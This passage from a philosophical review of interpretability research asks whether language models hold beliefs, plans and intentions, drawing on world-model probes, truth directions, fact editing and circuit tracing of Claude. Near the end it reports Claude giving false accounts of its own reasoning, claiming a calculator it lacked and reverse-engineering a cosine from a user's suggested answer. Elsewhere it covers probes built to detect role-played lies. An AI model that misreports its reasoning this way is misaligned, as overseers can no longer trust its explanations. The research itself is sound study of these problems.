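The researchers also tested detours by replacing some of each network's turns with the legal turn it ranked lowest. When they replaced 1 percent of the shortest-route network's turns, its share of valid routes fell from 99 to 66 percent. At 10 percent, it fell to 6 percent. The random-walk network was far more robust, but only about half its routes were valid when they replaced three quarters of its turns.

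Vafa and colleagues concluded that the networks were very far from recovering the street map. An interpretationist could stop attributing knowledge of the streets to the networks on this evidence, without examining their internal workings, because someone who knew the streets would cope with a detour.

### An accurate map behind bad directions

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate map inside the random-walk network. They could reliably read the taxi's current intersection from the activations for 99.6 percent of intersections. They also changed the stored position to a different intersection next to the destination. In 93 percent of 200 cases, the network predicted the turn that would reach the destination from the new position. It never predicted that turn without the change.

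They blame the errors on the network losing track of its location. Its representations of more than 4,500 intersections overlap in a small part of the activations. Long rides that are still far from the destination are rare in the training data, and on these rides the signal for the true intersection weakens and another can outweigh it. The network then predicts a turn that would be legal somewhere else, like a driver with a good map who is wrong about where she is. Intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar representations, so many of these mix-ups don't cause errors.

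When the researchers strengthened the signal for the correct position, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5 to 97.3 percent, and the success rate under detours rose from 63.1 to 71.9 percent. The model's failure to track its position therefore explains some of the errors, but more than a quarter of the detour rides still failed.

The other two networks were different:

| Training routes | Same-continuation score | Intersections reliably readable | Next intersections correctly read |
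| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shortest | 0.10 | 12.7% | 23.5% |
| Altered shortest | 0.05 | 17.1% | 12.2% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 99.6% | 89.2% |

Evidence from inside the networks thus undermined the conclusion that the random-walk network had no coherent map, but it fits that conclusion for the other two. The random-walk network had already ranked highest on behavior, but its behavior could not show whether its errors came from a bad map or from bad use of a good one.

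Beckmann and colleagues also found a "goal compass", a pattern that encodes the direction of the destination. After they removed it, the network still made legal turns but had much more difficulty reaching distant destinations. The network therefore represents which turns are possible at least partly separately from where it is heading. Internal realists look for this kind of separation when they distinguish beliefs from goals. However, a network could represent the direction of a destination without wanting to go there.

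### Predicting orbits without Newton

Johannes Kepler could predict the paths of planets before Isaac Newton explained them. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network that predicts orbits has gone beyond Kepler. They trained it on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated sequences, and it predicted new positions almost perfectly. Someone impressed by this might say that it believes Newton's law of gravitation, on which the force between a planet and the sun depends on their masses and the distance between them:

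*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂/*r*²

The test was behavioral. The researchers trained the network further on a small number of true forces and had it predict the rest. It did badly. They then searched for the formula that best described its predictions across many solar systems. For one sample, the formula was

*F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁))

which doesn't mention distance at all. Four other samples produced four other formulas, none of them Newton's. A comparison model that received the masses, relative positions and velocities directly recovered the correct law every time.

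The comparison is not quite fair, because a network trained only on positions may have had little chance to learn the masses that the formula requires. Doubling a light planet's mass doubles the sun's pull on it but hardly changes its path, since the heavier planet is also harder to move. The network could still have learned how the pull changes with distance, so the lack of information about mass explains only part of the failure.

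The result is good evidence against attributing a belief in Newton's law to the network, but it doesn't count against saying that the network expects a planet to be in a certain place next week, since Kepler had such expectations without knowing that law. Because further training changes the weights, the test shows what the network readily learns, which is only indirect evidence of what it contained before.

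Vafa and colleagues tested Othello networks in a similar way. They gave each board a random label, trained the networks on a few examples, and checked whether different lists of moves leading to the same board received the same label. A transformer first trained to predict Othello moves scored 0.703, where 1 is perfect, and one without that training scored 0.708. When they trained a network to predict the board, it often got some discs wrong, but the predicted board still had exactly the same legal moves as the real one. They suggest that the network recovers only "enough of" the board to predict which moves can come next.

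This is compatible with the earlier interventions, because a network can use a stored board to predict moves without using it when it learns something new.

### Whether a patchwork can be a belief

For an interpretationist, it doesn't matter that narrow rules produce the Othello predictions, because saying that the network believes certain discs are on certain squares predicts its moves almost perfectly and is far shorter than listing the rules. The network's poor results after further training on new tasks should worry her more. She could reply that a network with new weights is a different system. But if further training counts as a situation the system could meet in use, she has to expect beliefs about the board to help there too.

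Millhouse's test supports the attribution more clearly. A linear probe for the whole board needs three directions of 512 numbers for each of 64 squares, or 98,304 numbers in total, and the same probe works for every game. On his view, the discovery of "mine" and "yours" showed that a short interpretation had been available all along, but it did not make the network a better example of a believer.

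A functionalist can accept any number of narrow rules as long as they feed a shared state that other parts of the network use. People judge distance from many separate cues, and nobody concludes that they have no beliefs about distance. Flipping one stored disc changes every prediction that depends on it, even if the resulting board could never occur, whereas changing one row of Blockhead's table changes only that row's output.

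The strict version of internal realism also requires beliefs to be separate internal states that share parts when their contents overlap. Researchers can flip the network's representation of the disc on E6 without flipping the one for C4, so the states are separate enough. But the probes use different directions for different squares, and their success doesn't show that "mine on E6" and "mine on C4" share a part that means "mine". Another difficulty is that Stalnaker's definition ties belief to desire, and a network trained on random games has no evident desire to win. McCarthy could still credit the network with beliefs about the board.

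Schwitzgebel could treat the network as an in-between case, since it behaves like someone who knows the board when it predicts moves but not when it learns a new task. That seems to be the best description of the present evidence. If different tasks rely on different states, as the late-game shortcuts and the labeling test suggest, that would be a better reason to deny that the network has beliefs about the board than the narrow rules that produce the stored board, which are no reason at all. Researchers could check whether tasks share a state by training one network both to predict moves and to report which player has more discs, then flipping a single stored disc. If both answers changed to fit the altered board, that would be much stronger evidence of a belief about that disc than the predicted moves alone can provide.

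## Belief and truth: evidence from truth probes and edited facts

The Othello researchers could compare their probe's output with the real board after every move. A language model trained on text about nearly everything has no single equivalent of the board, so researchers have looked for a more general internal state that marks statements as true or false regardless of subject. If a model had such a state and used it, they could find out whether it believes that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris without having to trust its answer.

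### From labeled statements to a direction

The labeled statements for a truth probe are simple, such as "The city of Paris is in France" (true) and "The city of Denver is in Vietnam" (false). Researchers feed them to the model one at a time and record the activations at one layer, usually at the final period, where attention can bring in information from the whole sentence.

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, turned these recordings into a probe by taking the average activations for true statements, *μ*₊, and subtracting the average for false ones, *μ*₋:

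*θ* = *μ*₊ − *μ*₋

Suppose each recording had only two numbers, with averages of (3, 1) for true statements and (1, 1) for false ones. The truth direction *θ* would be (2, 0), and the midpoint between the averages would be (2, 1). A new statement at (2.6, 4) lies (0.6, 3) from the midpoint. Multiplying each of these numbers by the matching number in *θ* and adding the results gives 2 × 0.6 + 0 × 3 = 1.2. This is positive, so the probe classifies the statement as true. The second number has no effect because its average is the same for true and false statements.

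Researchers often evaluate probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen true statement higher than a randomly chosen false one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means the probe scores every false statement above every true one.

As in the Othello research, testing probes on an untrained network shows how much of a high score comes from the probe itself. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on a model with random weights. On statements about animals, these probes scored between 0.50 and 0.58, while the same kinds of probe scored 1.0 on the trained model. The information therefore comes from the trained model, but any property that goes along with truth in the chosen statements would produce the same score.

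### Why early probes failed on "not"

In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell published an influential truth probe, a small neural network trained on a language model's activations to classify statements on several topics as true or false. It was right more than 80 percent of the time on common facts, but none of the statements contained a negation. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 percent, even after the probes had some training on other negated sentences. The probes had therefore learned to detect something other than truth.

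The probes may have detected how likely the text was rather than whether it was true. For statements about cities, Marks and Tegmark found a correlation of 0.85 between truth and the probability that a model assigns to the text. For the negated versions, the correlation was −0.63, because the most likely country after "The city of Paris is not in" is still France. A probe for likely text would therefore do well on the original statements and badly on the negated ones.

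To rule this out, they trained a comparison probe on text that made no factual claims and ended in either a very likely or a less likely token. It did worse than chance on some datasets, especially where truth and likelihood did not match. On the two larger models they tested, their truth probes did much better. Probes trained only on statements about which of two numbers is larger or smaller were more than 95 percent accurate on statements about Spanish translations.

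Marks and Tegmark also changed the activations of a model with 13 billion parameters. They showed it two labeled examples, then a new statement followed by "This statement is:", and added *θ*, a direction derived from statements about cities and their denials, at the end of the new statement. For false statements, this moved the model's preference between "TRUE" and "FALSE" 85 percent of the way from its usual value to its usual value for true statements. Subtracting *θ* from true statements moved the preference 97 percent of the way in the other direction. A direction from logistic regression, a standard way of fitting a classifier, produced shifts of only 33 and 52 percent, although it classified the statements about equally well. A probe's accuracy is thus a poor guide to whether the model uses what the probe detects.

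The comparison direction for likely text complicates this result. It classified truth poorly, yet it closed 70 and 54 percent of the gap. The test used Spanish translations, whose truth and likelihood correlate at 0.95, so it could hardly distinguish the two. Repeating the test on negated statements would have been more informative.

### Two directions for truth

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained why probes trained without negations fail. They approximated a model's activations for a statement as

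*a* = *μ* + *τt*_G + *τpt*_P

where *μ* is the average for the topic, *τ* is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and *p* is 1 for ordinary statements and −1 for negated ones. The general direction *t*_G points from false to true in both cases. The other direction, *t*_P, points from false to true for ordinary statements and from true to false for negated ones.

A probe that has seen only ordinary statements learns the sum of the two directions. One can work out from the formula how much higher it will score true negated statements than false ones:

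2(*t*_G + *t*_P) · (*t*_G − *t*_P) = 2(|*t*_G|² − |*t*_P|²)

If *t*_G is longer than *t*_P, the probe also works on negated statements. If the two are equally long, it does no better than chance on them, and if *t*_P is longer, it labels the true ones false and the false ones true.

Bürger and colleagues used the general direction to build a classifier that was about 94 percent accurate on topics it was not trained on. They then had a model play 26 roles, with and without a reason to lie. In one, an estate agent who badly needed to sell a house with hidden termites told a buyer that he knew of no bug problems. The classifier was again about 94 percent accurate on the 104 replies that were clearly lies or clearly truthful, compared with 79 percent for logistic regression. They did not test how changing these two directions affects a model's answers.

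Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes at every layer of a model with 8 billion parameters. Between layers 4 and 10, a probe trained on ordinary statements about cities classified such statements almost perfectly but got almost all of their denials wrong. By the middle layers, the probes classified both correctly. The strengths of the two directions changed as the formula requires. At layer 7, *t*_P accounted for about 38 percent of the variation related to truth and *t*_G for about 10 percent. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues had studied, each accounted for about a third, and in later layers *t*_G accounted for the larger share. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the pair of directions is a temporary stage in the computation. An early layer may encode the association between Paris and France, and later ones may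 incorporate the effect of "not".

### Larger models and harder statements

Bao and colleagues suspected that the models, not the probes, were responsible for the failure on negations. They trained probes on ordinary statements about six topics and tested them on the negations of those statements. The probes failed on every topic in the weakest model, Llama-2-7B, succeeded on four topics in mid-sized models, and succeeded on all six in the strongest, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. However, the researchers counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success. They also studied only one layer per model. In the 8-billion-parameter model they used layer 12, where the two directions are about equally strong, and a later layer might have given a better result.

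Poulis and colleagues found that probes trained on simpler statements can do poorly on harder ones, even without negation. One dataset included statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." A probe trained on two-city lists scored 0.57 on these five-city lists, while a probe trained on five-city lists scored 0.82. The model therefore had some information about which claims were correct, but the probe trained on shorter lists could not detect it. Probes trained on sums with one operation also did much worse on sums with two or three.

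The truth direction also depends on the wording around a statement. When the researchers put "Is the following correct?" in front of simple facts, the direction became almost perpendicular to the one they had found without the question. All four models in this study had fewer than 10 billion parameters, and the harder statements were also longer. The researchers did not compare the probes with the models' own answers, so in some cases there may have been no belief to find.

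### True, widely believed, likely or agreeable

A successful truth probe could be tracking what the model takes to be true, what most people believe, what people are likely to write, or what the user would like to hear. For larger models, the results on the negated statements are good evidence that the probe isn't tracking what people are likely to write.

Popular belief is harder to rule out. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their probes may track it, as do Bao and colleagues, since almost everyone agrees about which country Paris is in. Testing probes on common misconceptions, such as the claim that bats are blind, would help distinguish popular belief from truth. In 2023, several of the Othello researchers found a truth direction using questions written to draw out false answers. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) describes how pushing activations along this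 direction made models more truthful. If the direction had represented popular opinion, the push should have produced more misconceptions. But a probe trained only on statements about cities may find a different direction.

There is less evidence about agreeableness. *Not One Belief* (2026) mentions an experiment with two language models working together, in which one model's assertion shifted its partner's internal representation of whether a claim was true. People also change their minds when a partner tells them something, so the shift could be a sign of belief or of going along with the partner. A better test would have a user say that she would be delighted if the Eiffel Tower were in Rome. Her preference is not evidence about where the tower is, so it should not change a state that represents the model's belief.

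*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) uses role-play to test probes. It defines a model's "default belief" as what the ordinary assistant consistently says when it has no incentive to lie. The researchers sample five answers to each question, then have the model play a character who contradicts those answers and check whether probes still detect the default belief. Because this definition of belief is interpretationist, they are judging an internal measure by a behavioral standard. They also discard questions that the assistant gets wrong, so the test cannot separate what the model believes from what is true.

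*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* compares claims that people of some past era believed with claims that were false even by their standards. Suppose a model plays a medieval astronomer. If its truth direction marked "The sun goes around the earth" as true but still marked as false the claims the astronomer would also have rejected, the role would have changed more than what the model said.

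The most direct way to separate belief from truth is to examine a model's mistakes, because a belief probe should agree with the model even when the model is wrong. Bao and colleagues had a model answer trivia questions, and 55 percent of its answers were correct. Their probe accepted 80 percent of the answers, of which 64 percent were correct. These figures imply that only about 20 percent of the rejected answers were correct, so the probe was useful as a filter. But more than a third of the answers it accepted were wrong. A belief probe was right to accept those answers if the model believed them and wrong if the model was only guessing, but comparing the answers with the facts cannot show which was the case.

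### Moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome

Researchers can also try to change a belief. In 2022, Meng and colleagues did this by editing single facts in a model's weights, in one example changing the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to Rome. To locate a fact, they gave a model a sentence that ended just before the answer and added random noise to the vectors for the subject's name, so that the model could no longer complete the sentence correctly. They then restored the original activations piece by piece to see which ones brought the answer back. The results pointed to multi-layer perceptrons in the middle layers, at the last token of the name. Meng and colleagues treated one of these perceptrons as a memory that receives a pattern for the tower and returns facts about it, and adjusted its weights so that the same pattern returned Rome.

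The change carried over to reworded questions and mostly did not affect other subjects. This is some evidence for the separate storage that Ramsey, Stich and Garon looked for but did not find in their small network. It is weaker evidence about where the fact was stored, because Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that the tracing method was a poor guide to which layer to edit, and that edits could work well in layers it had not identified.

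The edits also changed less than a change of belief would. Meng and colleagues noted that each edit works in one direction, so a model that now puts the tower in Rome may still leave it out when asked for Rome's landmarks. Getting both right takes two edits. In 2023, Cohen and colleagues found that editing methods often failed to update facts that follow from an edit, such as which country the tower is in. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better.

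After such an edit, the travel-booking model might say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome and then recommend a hotel near the Seine to someone visiting it. An interpretationist would have little reason to say that the model believed the tower was in Rome, because that belief would predict the answer but not the hotel recommendation. An internal realist should be just as doubtful, because someone who really thought the tower had moved would change many other opinions too, and the edited state does not combine with the model's other information in that way.

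*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* reports a 2025 finding by Slocum and colleagues that training a model on new text can implant beliefs that behave much like genuine knowledge, although beliefs that contradict basic facts about the world remain brittle. This pattern makes sense if new claims have to fit with what the model already represents, because a false claim about gravity conflicts with far more of it than a false claim about an obscure event does.

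### Registering what a user wants and doing something else

For a state to count as a belief, it has to guide behavior, and some accurate states seem to do so only weakly. *Not One Belief* cites Orgad and colleagues' finding that a model may encode the correct answer to a question while giving a wrong one. *They Infer What You Meant*, published in July 2026 by the independent researcher Alex Kwon, examines a similar gap in more detail. Kwon used pairs of messages in which a user shares something she has made. One message in each pair opened by showing that she wanted recognition ("I'm proud of this one"), and the other by inviting criticism ("Be blunt"). Both ended identically, for example with "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now."

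A probe on the activations just before the reply distinguished the two kinds of message perfectly in all six models, even when the opening used wording absent from the probe's training data. A classifier based only on word counts was 48 percent accurate. Yet three of the models gave unwanted feedback to 35–43 percent of the users who wanted recognition. When Kwon shifted these models' activations along a direction closely related to what the probe had found, the share of replies that respected the user's wish rose from 57–65 percent to 85–98 percent.

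Comparing layers also suggests a gap between representing the user's wish and acting on it. In one model, the probe was already perfectly accurate at layer 24, but intervening there made almost no difference. The same intervention at layer 28 led the model to respect the wish every time. Kwon notes that many features, including ones a model does act on, may become readable at earlier layers than those where intervening on them changes behavior, so this ordering alone doesn't show that the model ignores what it represents.

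The same three models gave feedback to between 68 and 80 percent of the users who asked for it, about twice as often as they gave it to users who wanted recognition. What the user wanted therefore affected the replies by default, though not reliably, so "ignores" would be too strong.

The models may also have a belief about what the user wants that their replies don't reveal, since the replies depend on any desires of their own as well. A friend can know that someone wants praise for a short story and still suggest a better ending because she wants the story to be good. A model trained to be helpful might do the same. One of Kwon's results fits this explanation. When the prompt included an instruction to "consider what this person is looking for", the share of replies that respected the wish for recognition fell from 65 to 45 percent, perhaps because paying more attention to the user gave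 the model more reason to help.

Asking the models what the user wants would test this. If they answered correctly and still offered feedback, their goals would be the more likely explanation. If they answered incorrectly while the probe could still detect what she wants, the case that the state is not a belief would be much stronger, because it would guide neither what they say about the user nor how they treat her.

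Kwon's intervention also suppressed feedback that users had explicitly requested, which fell from 77 to 7 percent in one model and from 80 to 12 percent in another. In Kwon's study of whether users wanted to be heard or wanted a solution, a probe distinguished the two fairly well, but steering the model along the direction the probe found worked no better than steering it along random directions.

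### How the evidence scores

Truth probes do best on Herrmann and Levinstein's first condition, accuracy. On simple, settled facts, several kinds of probe are right more than 90 percent of the time, which is enough to meet this condition.

The evidence on coherence is mixed. In larger models, and in the later layers of some smaller ones, the same direction classifies a statement and its denial oppositely, and it often works for statements joined by "and" or "or". But most of these tests check only that true statements score higher than false ones. A probe could pass them and still assign incoherent probabilities, such as 0.9 to the statement that the tower is in Paris and 0.4 to its denial. Edited facts are less coherent, since an edit can change the location a model gives for the tower without changing its other answers that depend on that location.

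The probes do worst on uniformity. Statements about cities, counting and arithmetic seem to need different probes, and putting a short question before a statement can change the truth direction. Herrmann and Levinstein would accept a method that looked in different layers for statements of different complexity, as long as it worked across subjects. Nobody could confidently use the probes described here to read a model's opinion on a disputed medical question.

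As for use, Marks and Tegmark's interventions show that a truth direction can affect what a model says when asked whether a statement is true. This is the easiest case because the question is about truth itself. Marks and Tegmark did not check whether the same change would also alter a hotel recommendation or a booking, which is the test the invented direction *T* failed.

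## Reasoning and planning: evidence from traced circuits

People usually explain why the travel-booking model booked Paris by crediting it with reasoning as well as beliefs. They say it decided to send the user there because she wanted to see the Eiffel Tower and the tower is in Paris. An internal realist thinks this explanation is true only if states inside the model led from one step to the next. Circuit tracing can sometimes show this, but a truth probe can't, because it reads a single state and not what that state leads to.

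In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used circuit tracing to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in October 2024.

### A graph of one answer

A graph of the model's own units would be unreadable. The researchers therefore trained a transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but takes over the work of the model's multi-layer perceptrons instead of reproducing activations. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, describe the simplest kind, which stands in for one perceptron:

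*z* = *f*(*W*₁*h* + *b*₁)

*ĥ* = *W*₂*z* + *b*₂

The vector *h* is the perceptron's input, *z* lists how active each feature is, and *ĥ* estimates the perceptron's output. *f* is an ordinary nonlinear function. Training adjusts the *W*s and *b*s until the estimate is close, even though almost every entry in *z* is zero.

Lindsey and colleagues' transcoder has 30 million features across all the layers. They replaced the original model's perceptrons with the transcoder, which produced a replacement model that behaves only approximately like the original. For each prompt, they copied the original's attention patterns and added correction terms for the remaining difference. Nobody can interpret the corrections, but their size shows how much the features leave unexplained.

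With attention fixed, the influences on a feature add together. Suppose the features that promote the word "Austin" receive 5 units of input from features for Texas, 3 from features for naming a capital, 1 directly from features for Dallas and 2 from the corrections. The attribution graph would have four arrows with those weights. The researchers then remove the weak arrows, group features with related meanings by hand and name each group.

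The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. To test it, the researchers strengthen or suppress the same features in Claude itself and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts. They report that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published are successes, so they show what can happen inside the model but not how often it happens.

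### From Dallas to Austin

Claude completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It may have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas. Or it may have learned that "Austin" tends to follow sentences that mention Dallas and a capital. Millière and Buckner warn that language models can be right for the wrong reasons, so a correct answer is only defeasible evidence of the competence it seems to show.

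In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for "capital" activate features for naming a capital. Both routes lead to "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and Claude named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, Claude completed the sentence with something that wasn't a capital.

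The researchers then replaced Dallas with Oakland in the prompt and identified the features that represented California. When they suppressed the Texas features in the original prompt and activated the California ones, Claude answered "Sacramento". This is the best evidence for the two steps. The prompt still contained "Dallas", so a direct association between Dallas and Austin would not have produced "Sacramento". The California features must have combined with whatever represented the request for a capital.

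But the graph also has a direct path from Dallas to Austin. It is right to say that the model made an inference, but a memorized association also contributed, just as the tower and the sister's address could both have led to the booking for Paris.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published by Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic in July 2026, repeats the swap on newer models with 50 two-step prompts. In one, the model had to give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. Swapping "spider" for "ant" inside the model changed its answer from 8 to 6. Such swaps made the expected answer the model's top choice in 54 percent of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. In the remaining cases, the model may have used a shortcut, or the swap may have missed part of the middle step.

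An internal realist still has to locate the belief that Dallas is in Texas. The features represent Dallas and Texas but not the claim that Dallas is in Texas, which is an instance of Chalmers's complaint about features in general. The best candidate for the belief is the connection that makes the Dallas features activate the Texas features, which fits Chalmers's suggestion that standing beliefs lie in the weights. It is less clear that this connection is a separate state of the kind a strict realist wants, since the researchers changed the features and not the connection.

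### The rabbit at the end of the line

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A model that produces one token at a time could write most of a line and look for a rhyme only at the end, and the researchers expected Claude to do this.

The important features were active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. Features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit", and the "rabbit" features later promoted the last word. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, Claude wrote a line that ended naturally in "habit". In a related test, the researchers pushed Claude away from both words and toward "green", which affected the last word only when they did it at the line break.

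The planned word also affected the words before it. The "rabbit" features activated features for comparisons, which helped to produce "like". With "rabbit" suppressed, Claude chose a transition that suited "habit" instead. In 25 other poems, the researchers switched on features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and 70 percent of the time Claude ended the next line with that word. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", for example, Claude originally wrote a line about the peaceful night. With "green" switched on, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green."

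These results support attributing a plan to Claude because they show that a state representing the last word came before the words leading up to it and helped determine them. The couplet alone could not support this, since someone improvising could have written the same couplet. The researchers found such states in only about half the poems they examined. In the others, Claude may not have planned, or the transcoder may have had no feature for the planned word.

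### Planning in other models

Hanna and Ameisen set a stricter standard for planning than being able to read a future word from a model's activations. If a model writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could predict many later numbers, although the task needs no plan. Hanna and Ameisen require an inner state that causes the model to write both the later word (forward planning) and the words that lead up to it (backward planning). When a model reads "The capital of Texas", features for Austin may already be active, and these may cause it to say "Austin" two words later. This is not backward planning, because the model would have written "is" anyway.

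They tested the open Qwen-3 models on the shortest possible plans. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose "a" or "an" before it writes "accountant". The models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters always chose "a". The one with 14 billion got more than 80 percent of the "an" cases right. Its features for accountants were active before it wrote the article, and switching such features off made it choose "an" less often. Multiplying their activations by five corrected many of the wrong answers, even in models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Neither change made much difference when "a" was correct, presumably because "a" is the more common article and the models choose it without these features.

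On couplets, by contrast, the larger Qwen models rhymed more than half the time and often identified a rhyme in advance, but they seldom used it to shape the rest of the line. Ameisen also worked on the Claude study, so the results probably don't differ because the two teams defined planning differently.

Maar and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, reach a more positive conclusion. By adding a vector to the activations at the end of the first line, they could change both the rhyme and the words leading up to it, in models with as few as 1 billion parameters. The position where this works varies by model. In Gemma 2 9B, they describe a feature for words that rhyme with "night" that is active on the last word of the first line and on the line break after it, but not on the break after the second line, when no further rhyme is due. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B does not activate in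 the same way at the line break, and adding a vector there to change the rhyme doesn't work.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. A model that writes toward a rhyme researchers have inserted can follow a plan, but it may not make one without that intervention. Hanna and Ameisen likewise induced some planning in the Qwen models by steering them toward a chosen word in prose. *Where's the Plan?* (2026), a separate study of couplets, uses a test closer to normal generation. It counts a position as a causally active planning site only if replacing the activations there with those from a run with another rhyme redirects the output toward that rhyme.

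Newer Claude models still plan at least some rhymes. Gurnee and colleagues gave one a line ending in "night" and had it complete the couplet. It wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." When they replaced "fight" with "light" inside the model before it wrote the last two words, the line ended with "morning light" instead.

Whether a model planned its rhyme depends on the model and perhaps on the poem. A reader who saw only finished couplets from Qwen and Claude could easily conclude that both had planned the rhyme, and would be wrong about Qwen.

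### Whether a planned word is an intention

If someone intends to end a line with "rabbit", there is more to it than having the word in mind early. The philosopher Iwan Williams, in *Intention-like representations in language models?*, takes five conditions from work by Bratman and others and applies them to two kinds of inner state. One is the kind found in the couplets, features that promote a particular output. The other is the function vector, a state that stands for a task. A model that has seen "hot, cold" and "tall, short", for example, can form a state that makes it give the opposite of the next word. Friedman and Duede report his results in *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior*:

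| Condition | What it requires | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Directive function | The state's job is to make things match its content | Plausibly met |
| Distant outcomes | It can concern something well ahead | Met for at least ten tokens |
| Abstraction | Different outcomes could satisfy it | Met |
| Commitment | It is stable, fits with other intentions and settles the matter | Doubtful |
| Planning | It belongs to a larger system of plans | Met only in part |

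There is a strong case that the "green" features meet the first condition. Ward (2026) argues that states which direct behavior count as representations because they help to explain how a system reaches an outcome under varying conditions. The features do this, since they led Claude to the same last word from very different first lines. The second condition is easy to meet if a state has to last only ten tokens, which is about a line of verse. An intention to book a trip may have to last through hours of work.

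Williams's main doubt is about commitment. A person who has decided on a word normally stops considering the others, but in the language models a word that loses out can still affect the line. In Friedman and Duede's example, a model settles on "hat" but still writes a line that would also suit "cat". The models' states also don't exclude one another as firmly as a person's intentions do. Williams concludes that if these states are intentions, they are intentions in a different sense from ours.

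Friedman and Duede reply that people often plan with a fallback in mind. A traveler who intends to see the Eiffel Tower on Saturday may choose a hotel that is also near a museum, in case it rains. The museum affects how she carries out her plan, but she still intends to see the tower. A model that keeps "cat" available may be doing something similar.

This is a good reply to the claim that any influence from the second word rules out commitment, but it doesn't show that the model is committed to the first. Claude switched to "habit" when the researchers suppressed "rabbit", but that would happen whether "habit" was a fallback or the two words were merely competing and the stronger one won. Researchers could tell these apart by slightly boosting "habit" halfway through the line. If the words are only competing and nearly equal, a slight boost should change the ending. A model committed to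 "rabbit" should keep that ending until something makes it unworkable.

The poems that ended in "green" are a further reason for doubt. "Green" doesn't rhyme with "light", so it spoiled the couplet Claude was supposed to be writing. Someone who had chosen a last word for its rhyme would drop it on noticing that it didn't rhyme. Such features normally help Claude rhyme, but the ones the researchers switched on controlled the line even when the result didn't rhyme. This may be because the researchers activated them so strongly. The "rabbit" features, which became active without intervention, did depend on the rhyme, since features for its sound activated them. It would help to know whether Claude abandons a word it chose by itself when the user asks for a different rhyme.

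An interpretationist can attribute the intention without finding a single state that meets all five conditions. She needs to know whether Claude sticks to its choice, adapts to obstacles and fits its choice to its other aims, and a couplet offers little evidence about this.

### Adding one way and describing another

When Claude adds 36 and 59, two calculations run in parallel. One estimates that the sum is near 92. The other uses the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the sum ends in 5. Together they give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

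Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it got the answer. It said it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Schools teach this method, but Claude hadn't used it. The graph for this conversation had the same features as the graph for the sum alone, so being asked questions hadn't made Claude switch methods.

If anything, the discovery supports saying that Claude can add and that it believes the sum is 95. The features for 6 plus 9 are also active in tables of astronomical measurements and in academic references. In one reference to volume 36 of a journal, Claude predicted 1995 as the year of publication, in effect by adding 36 to 1959. When the researchers replaced the features for 6 plus 9 with ones for 9 plus 9, it predicted 1998. A model that had only memorized sums in the form "36 + 59 =" would have no such features to reuse.

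An interpreter has to reject Claude's account of its method, because it includes steps Claude never took, such as carrying the 1. Claude's mistakes might not reveal this. Someone who forgets to carry the 1 gets 85 instead of 95, but so would a model that estimated the sum at 86 and correctly worked out that it ends in 5. Looking inside the model corrected an attribution that an interpreter with only ordinary transcripts might have kept.

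Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Claude learned to add and to explain addition separately. In their view, it learned the two calculations by being trained to predict text, and it learned what people say about carrying from explanations in that text. If so, its false explanation is not a lie, because there is no evidence that Claude had access to the true one and hid it.

Written reasoning that comes before an answer can be just as misleading. When a problem required a square root, Claude wrote out its steps and did compute the root. But when asked for the cosine of 23,423, which it can't work out directly, it claimed to have used a calculator it didn't have, and the graph showed no sign of a real calculation. In a third case, the user said he had already worked the problem out and got 4. The next step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so Claude worked backward from 4 and reported a cosine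 of 0.8.

Someone reading the third answer would say that Claude believed the cosine was 0.8 and therefore concluded that the answer was 4. In fact, Claude got the 0.8 from the 4 that the user had suggested. In this case, the reader could also have discovered the mistake from Claude's behavior. When the researchers changed the user's suggested answer, Claude's reasoning changed to reach the new one, whereas in the square-root problem it got the right result whatever the user suggested.

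### What a model can report

Some of what happens inside a model does affect its answers about itself. Gurnee and colleagues looked for the inner states that make this possible. For each word in a model's vocabulary, they calculated the direction in the activations that would make the model more likely to say that word, now or later, averaged over a thousand varied texts. A concept is in reportable form when the direction for its word is strongly present, even if the model never says the word.

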